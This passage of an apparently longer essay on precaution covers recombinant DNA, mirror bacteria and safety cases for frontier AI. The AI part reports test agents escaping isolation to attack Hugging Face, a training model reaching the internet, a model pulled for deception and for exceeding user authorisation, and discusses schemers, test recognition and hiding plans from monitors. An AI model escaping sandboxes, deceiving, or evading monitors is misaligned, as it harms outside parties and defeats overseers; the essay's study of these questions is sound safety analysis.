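Some scientists regard the episode as a false alarm. James Watson came to regret signing the letter. Under the rules, a Harvard team had to take its work on the insulin gene to a military laboratory in England in 1978 to find strict enough containment. Berg continued to defend the meeting because it had allowed research to proceed with public trust and the rules had loosened as evidence came in. Other critics thought the process had not been cautious enough, because the scientists who wanted to do the research had dominated it and the meeting had set aside deliberate misuse, such as biological weapons.

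The absence of harm during the strict years could mean that the experiments were safe or that the precautions worked. The decades since are more informative, because researchers have done enormous numbers of such experiments with little containment. The original fear was probably mistaken for the common experiments, but the pause lasted only about seven months, and nobody had the evidence to dismiss the danger in 1974. The case could reasonably count as a fifth regulatory false alarm, and its absence from the list of 88 is another sign that the list is incomplete.

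### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from molecules in only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* against doing so.

Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. According to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024), 38 researchers feared that such a bacterium could infect people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that such organisms might become possible within 10 to 30 years.

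Chemistry World reports that the group considered the benefits of mirror bacteria limited, because there are other ways to make the unusual molecules they could produce. The group recommended against creating mirror bacteria unless "compelling evidence" emerged that they would not be dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make them and sets a high standard of evidence. The decision rule from the laboratory example supports both choices, because the benefit is small and the possible loss is enormous.

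Some of the scientists who signed the warning had been trying to build mirror cells themselves. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, they recalled hoping for drugs that the body would not break down. A warning is somewhat more credible when it means giving up one's own project, although the people who give it can still be wrong.

The prediction has not persuaded everyone. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported Dr Perrin's view that the analysis should have said more about how the immune system could respond, how complicated it is for a microbe to cause disease, and how many existing drugs might help. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, which explains the warning for general readers, accepts that mirror bacteria might turn out to be a much smaller threat or none at all. Researchers can test part of the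 argument by studying how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, but they can't test a whole mirror bacterium without making one. With recombinant DNA, by contrast, scientists could test the hazard in weakened bacteria and mice.

If everyone follows the recommendation, nobody may ever learn whether the warning was right. Mirror life would then be missing from lists of either disasters or false alarms. Maynard made the same point about drugs that companies abandon early.

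Most of the later argument has been about which research to limit. Mirror molecules could be useful as drugs, but some of the research on them also brings mirror organisms closer. *Mirror Life* (2025) points to a commentary in *Nature* on whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop, and to meetings in Britain and the United States about possible limits. The National Academies published a record of the US meeting, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Von Neumann's problem of separating the lions from the lambs applies here, although a rule against making a complete organism would still allow much of the useful chemistry.

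Several organisations have supported some kind of limit on mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a statement from a 2025 conference marking the Asilomar anniversary opposed creating mirror life unless research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium as a precaution. The UK's main public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. One biosecurity expert was disappointed that an immediate moratorium had not followed.

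In February 2026, the World Health Organization stated in its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* that scientists had begun early work towards mirror bacteria. The next month, according to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to create mirror life was growing, because laboratories had built several of the basic parts. Making a whole cell was still impossible, but the board warned that further progress could lower the cost and allow more people to try. A voluntary agreement among a few specialist laboratories would then offer less protection than it does while the work is so difficult.

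## Safety cases for frontier AI

A developer may have a proof about one part of a system, test results for another and a clean operating record for an earlier version. To judge what this evidence shows together, engineers often write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They stress that a safety case must be an argument about outcomes, so a company that lists the tests it ran must also explain why passing them means that the system is safe enough.

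The author of a safety case divides a main claim into subclaims, gives evidence for each, and argues that together they establish the main claim. The author also states the conditions under which the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example for an AI model that anyone can use online. A simplified version looks like this:

```
CLAIM: The chance that the model causes an event killing at
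       least 1,000 people is below 1 in 10 million a year.

ARGUMENT: It could not cause such an event without certain
          abilities, and it has none of them.

   SUBCLAIM: The list of dangerous abilities is complete.
      Evidence: a study of possible risks, expert advice

   SUBCLAIM: The model has no ability on the list.
      Evidence: test results, attacks by outside testers

   SUBCLAIM: It will not gain one while people are using it.
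      Evidence: forecasts of improvements after release
```

The sketch allows for some further training and for a year of expected improvements in the software and prompts that people use with the model. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer must write a new safety case.

By the rule of three, supporting the main claim from the record alone would take 30 million years of use without a disaster, so nearly all the confidence has to come from the argument. Even if reviewers are 99% sure of each subclaim, there could be a 3% chance that at least one is false. If a false subclaim would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, the total risk could be 3 in 100,000 a year, 300 times the limit. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

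### Reactors, oil platforms and the Nimrod

Regulators in industries such as energy and transport traditionally gave companies design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that a company could follow every rule without examining the overall safety of its plant. Safety cases were the alternative. In Britain, a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957 led Parliament to create an inspectorate for nuclear plants, and operators had to justify the safety of each plant to get a licence. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for every installation, and the government made this a legal duty in 1992.

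This approach places the burden of proof on the operator, because reviewers are supposed to assume a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. But they can easily assume the opposite. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Officials had approved the Nimrod's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have found the design flaws that led to the fire. The people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality. NASA's managers had made a similar mistake about the Space Shuttle's worn seals.

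Haddon-Cave suggested calling safety cases "risk cases" so that people would look for ways the system could fail. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), the other main attempt to apply the method to AI, recommends that the developer write a safety case, independent experts write a risk case against it, and regulators decide after hearing both sides, as in a trial. Kent wanted a similar process for particle colliders.

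There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but this is weak support, because the people who approved the Nimrod's safety case presumably also believed that safety cases were effective.

### What an AI developer can argue

The simplest argument is that the AI cannot cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could support this. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists plans by which the AI or its users might cause a catastrophe, then designs simpler tasks that any AI capable of those plans should also be able to do. The developer trains the AI on these tasks, in case it has abilities it does not normally show. If the AI still fails, it probably could not carry out the plans.

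This resembles Bethe's argument about igniting the atmosphere, but the developer relies on the red team having thought of every serious plan rather than on a well-tested physical theory. Users may also combine the AI with other software in ways that the red team did not try.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2024 that the cleanest argument that the models of the time would not cause a catastrophe was probably that they were unable to. The company expected to need other arguments as models improved, and it was not yet clear how to rule out some threats from AI with sophisticated strategic abilities.

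A developer that can't argue that its AI is unable to cause a catastrophe can argue that its safeguards would stop the AI. Such "control" arguments assume that some of the models and users are trying as hard as they can to cause a catastrophe. For example, an AI might be able to develop a weapon if it had unrestricted access to the internet, but monitoring might stop it from doing so. A red team tries to get past the safeguards, so the argument can hold even if the AI has bad intentions, but only if the red team is about as good as the AI at finding weaknesses.

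The remaining option is to argue that the AI is trustworthy, meaning that it could cause a catastrophe but would not. The evidence is consistent good behaviour in a wide range of tests. However, the conditions of real use may differ from those of the tests. Joshua Clymer also points out in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* that some failures are too rare to show up in tests but common enough to happen in use, like the liver injuries from the painkiller bromfenac.

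Tests are even less informative about schemers. Clymer and colleagues thought that ruling out scheming would probably take fundamental advances in research. They also suggested that people may eventually have to ask AI advisers whether other AI systems are safe. But someone would first have to show that the advisers were trustworthy, so this approach still depends on an argument that some AI is trustworthy. They rated 16 specific arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how strong they could be and whether they would still work for much more powerful AI. None got the top rating on all three.

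### Who should bear the burden of proof?

In 2023 people who tested AI models often assumed that a model was safe unless they found something dangerous. One writer on AI policy argued that developers should instead have to show that a model is safe, much as drug companies have to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration, and that a government body or someone it approved should review the evidence. The writer wanted evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt" but accepted that nobody yet knew what would meet that standard.

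A critic replied that this amounted to banning AI development. The critic argued that demanding proof makes sense when people know which designs are safe and want companies to use them, but that nobody knew this about AI, so no company could satisfy the rule. Another commenter agreed that the burden belonged with developers but preferred to call it a "burden of evidence". This commenter expected that, in practice, a company would report how hard it had looked for problems and say it had found none.

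These two replies show why the burden of proof and the standard of evidence have to be settled together. If developers have to supply a literal proof, the critic is right that the rule works as a ban until somebody finds one. If they only have to report an unsuccessful search for problems, moving the burden changes little, because the model still passes unless someone finds a danger. A safety case can require more than such a report but less than a proof. Requiring one need not stop all development, since the developer of a fairly weak model can argue from inability. But the requirement would come closer to a ban as models became more capable and that argument stopped working.

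One AI safety researcher later gave figures for how hard this could become. If unusually favourable evidence reduced the chance that a developer's AI was scheming to 3%, the developer would still need another argument strong enough to divide the odds by 13 to bring the overall risk down to about 0.25%. The researcher thought there was only about a 15% chance that the evidence would be this favourable.

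Other participants disliked the comparison with drugs, because the FDA has sometimes kept safe and effective medicines from patients. One preferred a comparison with aviation, where regulators have a better reputation. Someone replied that too much caution in aviation mostly costs money, while delaying a useful AI system, like delaying a vaccine, could lead to deaths. That makes the FDA the more realistic model, but regulators would then have to count the harm from false alarms. Another participant feared that strict rules would hold back responsible companies and let less careful ones build powerful AI first. This is a real risk if the rules apply only to some companies or countries, but a much smaller one if they apply to everyone.

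### The failure of an assumption about isolation

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

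Testing agents' hacking ability is reasonable only if they can't reach real targets. The case for running such a test is therefore a control argument, and its most important premise is that the test environment is isolated. This premise turned out to be false. It was also hard to check beforehand, because it depended on how well the agents could get past barriers, which was close to what the test was meant to measure. A developer who is unsure how capable the agents are needs barriers that would hold even if the agents did much better than expected.

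The agents were also supposed to be isolated from each other. If each of 1,200 separate agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 11%, but a single escape might do limited harm. If the agents can communicate, one agent's discovery can help hundreds of others. This is a common-cause failure, like a fire that burns the cables of two reactor pumps. An argument that covered only one agent at a time would have left out this danger. Clymer and colleagues had recommended assessing each part of an AI system first and then how the parts could cause a catastrophe together.

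OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that a company should not rely only on a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. OpenAI began training its most advanced models without live internet access, monitoring their actions, and having its strongest models look for ways out of the sandbox. These layers of protection are separate, so a failure in one need not lead to an accident.

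On 20 September a model in training got limited access to the internet despite the new barriers. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This second escape is evidence that engineers should not assume a model is isolated because they have repaired the last known gap, much as Littlewood and Strigini argued that repaired software needs its own evidence.

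### What OpenAI reported in 2026

OpenAI decides which safeguards a model needs partly by how dangerous its capabilities are. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. A model with a "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm worse, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with a "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes to severe harm, also needs safeguards during development.

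In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Without waiting for proof of danger, the company applied its strictest controls to Astra and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. OpenAI thus placed the burden of proof on safety, although it also judged when that burden had been met.

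In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that could work on a task for a long time. When employees started to use it, it failed in ways that the tests before its internal release had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote tests based on these failures and later restored limited access. In September it cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's explanation that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised.

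When testers report finding no danger, they may have shown that the danger is absent, or they may only have failed to show that it is present.

| Possible danger | Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cyber ability in Astra | Preliminary signs in August that the model might have it | Not shown absent |
| New failures in the long-running model | Earlier tests missed them, but employees' use revealed them | Not shown present at first, later shown present |
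| Deception by GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results than its predecessor in tests | Shown present |
| Agents reaching the internet from a test or training run | Escapes in July and September | Shown present |
| Models undermining safeguards during internal use | Outside assessors began examining the records in November | At best, not shown present |

None of these dangers counts as shown absent. An inability argument would come closest, if a model failed simple versions of the necessary tasks even after training on them. For a danger that depends on what a model would choose to do, everything depends on how likely the search was to find it. Let *q* be the chance, before the search, that the model has a hidden problem, and *d* the chance that the search would detect it. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the problem is there is

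*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*].

Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a certain kind of advanced system. A search that finds no scheming lowers that chance to about 14% if it would have caught half of all schemers, 3% if it would have caught 90%, and 0.3% if it would have caught 99%. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. If every schemer caused a catastrophe, a search would have to catch 99.7% of them to meet that limit. Unless a developer estimates *d*, the share of schemers its search would catch, readers can't tell how much a clean result lowers the risk.

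### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, sets out what a safety case for training should contain. It calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complex and unexpected behaviour that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

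The technical part covers training the model to behave well, keeping it contained and monitoring what it does. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the management rules. Another employee must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent that includes a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must answer it. The senior reviewers include the chief scientist and the head of safety, and each of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, the company must be ready to pause every run it affects.

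These rules address several failures in the Nimrod's safety case. The dissent is a small version of a risk case, and the power to pause means an approved safety case can later stop being sufficient. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not apply when the company's employees or customers use a finished model.

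Mowshowitz considered the list far better than existing practice but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worried, among other things, about the guidelines' reliance on listing risks, a weakness they share with probabilistic risk assessment. He also wanted a model's attempt to break the rules to count as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it, which would give developers a record of near misses.

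### What critics doubt

People disagree about what counts as part of the system. Clymer and colleagues include all the running copies of a model, the software around them and the people who review their output. A safety case that covers less might be correct and still omit the part that fails, just as most of the errors in verified software were in the unproved code around the verified part. The July attack began in a test, so a safety case that covered only the released product would not have applied to it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should look for weaknesses in every service that a model could interact with during training, which partly addresses this problem.

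A second problem is that models may recognise tests and behave better during them, as some did in the experiments on anti-scheming training. This lowers *d*, and running more tests doesn't help if the model recognises all of them. OpenAI's guidelines therefore tell developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set a level at which training must stop. They also keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, because rewarding innocent-looking reasoning might teach the model to hide its real plans. These precautions are sensible, but they work only if a model's written reasoning continues to reflect what it is doing.

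Some safety researchers doubt that engineering is the right model for AI safety. Safety cases were developed for industrial plants and aircraft, where the main difficulty is complexity, whereas a scheming AI might look for gaps in the argument that it is safe. This is a good reason not to copy failure rates and checklists from other industries. It is a weaker objection to control arguments, which already assume that the AI is an opponent.

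The most persistent complaint is that companies assess themselves. Someone whose job is to build an argument for safety may stop looking for evidence against it. Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from researchers thinking more clearly, which requires them to be willing to find that the argument fails. Outside evaluators can help, but California lawmaker Rebecca Bauer-Kahan is concerned that they work under contracts with the companies whose products they examine, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

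OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six in the company for four months to examine four claims, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also by Mowshowitz, lists:

- Training did not reward models for undermining their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and attacks by red teams do not bring out such behaviour.
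- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim matters most, because it is about *d*. If monitors would usually detect a model that was planning to undermine its developers, then finding no attempts is good evidence that there were few or none. Otherwise, the second and third claims could be true only because the model hides its plans well or is waiting for a better opportunity.

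OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they had less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Altman had said the company would match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

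### Proposed limits and the law

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether people could reliably monitor the model. The proposal resembles what the writer on AI policy had asked for in 2023, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that it leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

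OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from having a model reason step by step. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a limit based on perplexity alone, which is a good reason to combine it with other tests, as OpenAI plans to do. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, because the company calculated them with internal code.

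The law so far requires less than this. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, makes certain developers publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who warn of serious risks (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the approach as letting companies choose their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later rules, since governments could do harm by acting too early or too late. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to the report.

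California passed two more laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for people who audit AI systems. The laws do not require companies to be audited, but an audit may reduce a company's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Days later, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered experts to consider stronger measures. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists several, including placing independent verifiers inside AI companies and requiring an emergency shutdown mechanism. Another proposal would add events like the Hugging Face attack to the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury, so an escape that hurt nobody could fall outside that part of the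 definition.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to test the models, protect them from theft, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act comes closer to requiring a safety case. Companies that sign it agree to explain in a report on each model why they consider its risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

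Neither California nor the EU requires a regulator to accept a developer's safety argument before the developer releases a model. Mowshowitz reports that Florida's attorney general sought a similar condition through the courts in September, asking for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was willing to work with states on rules for the whole industry.
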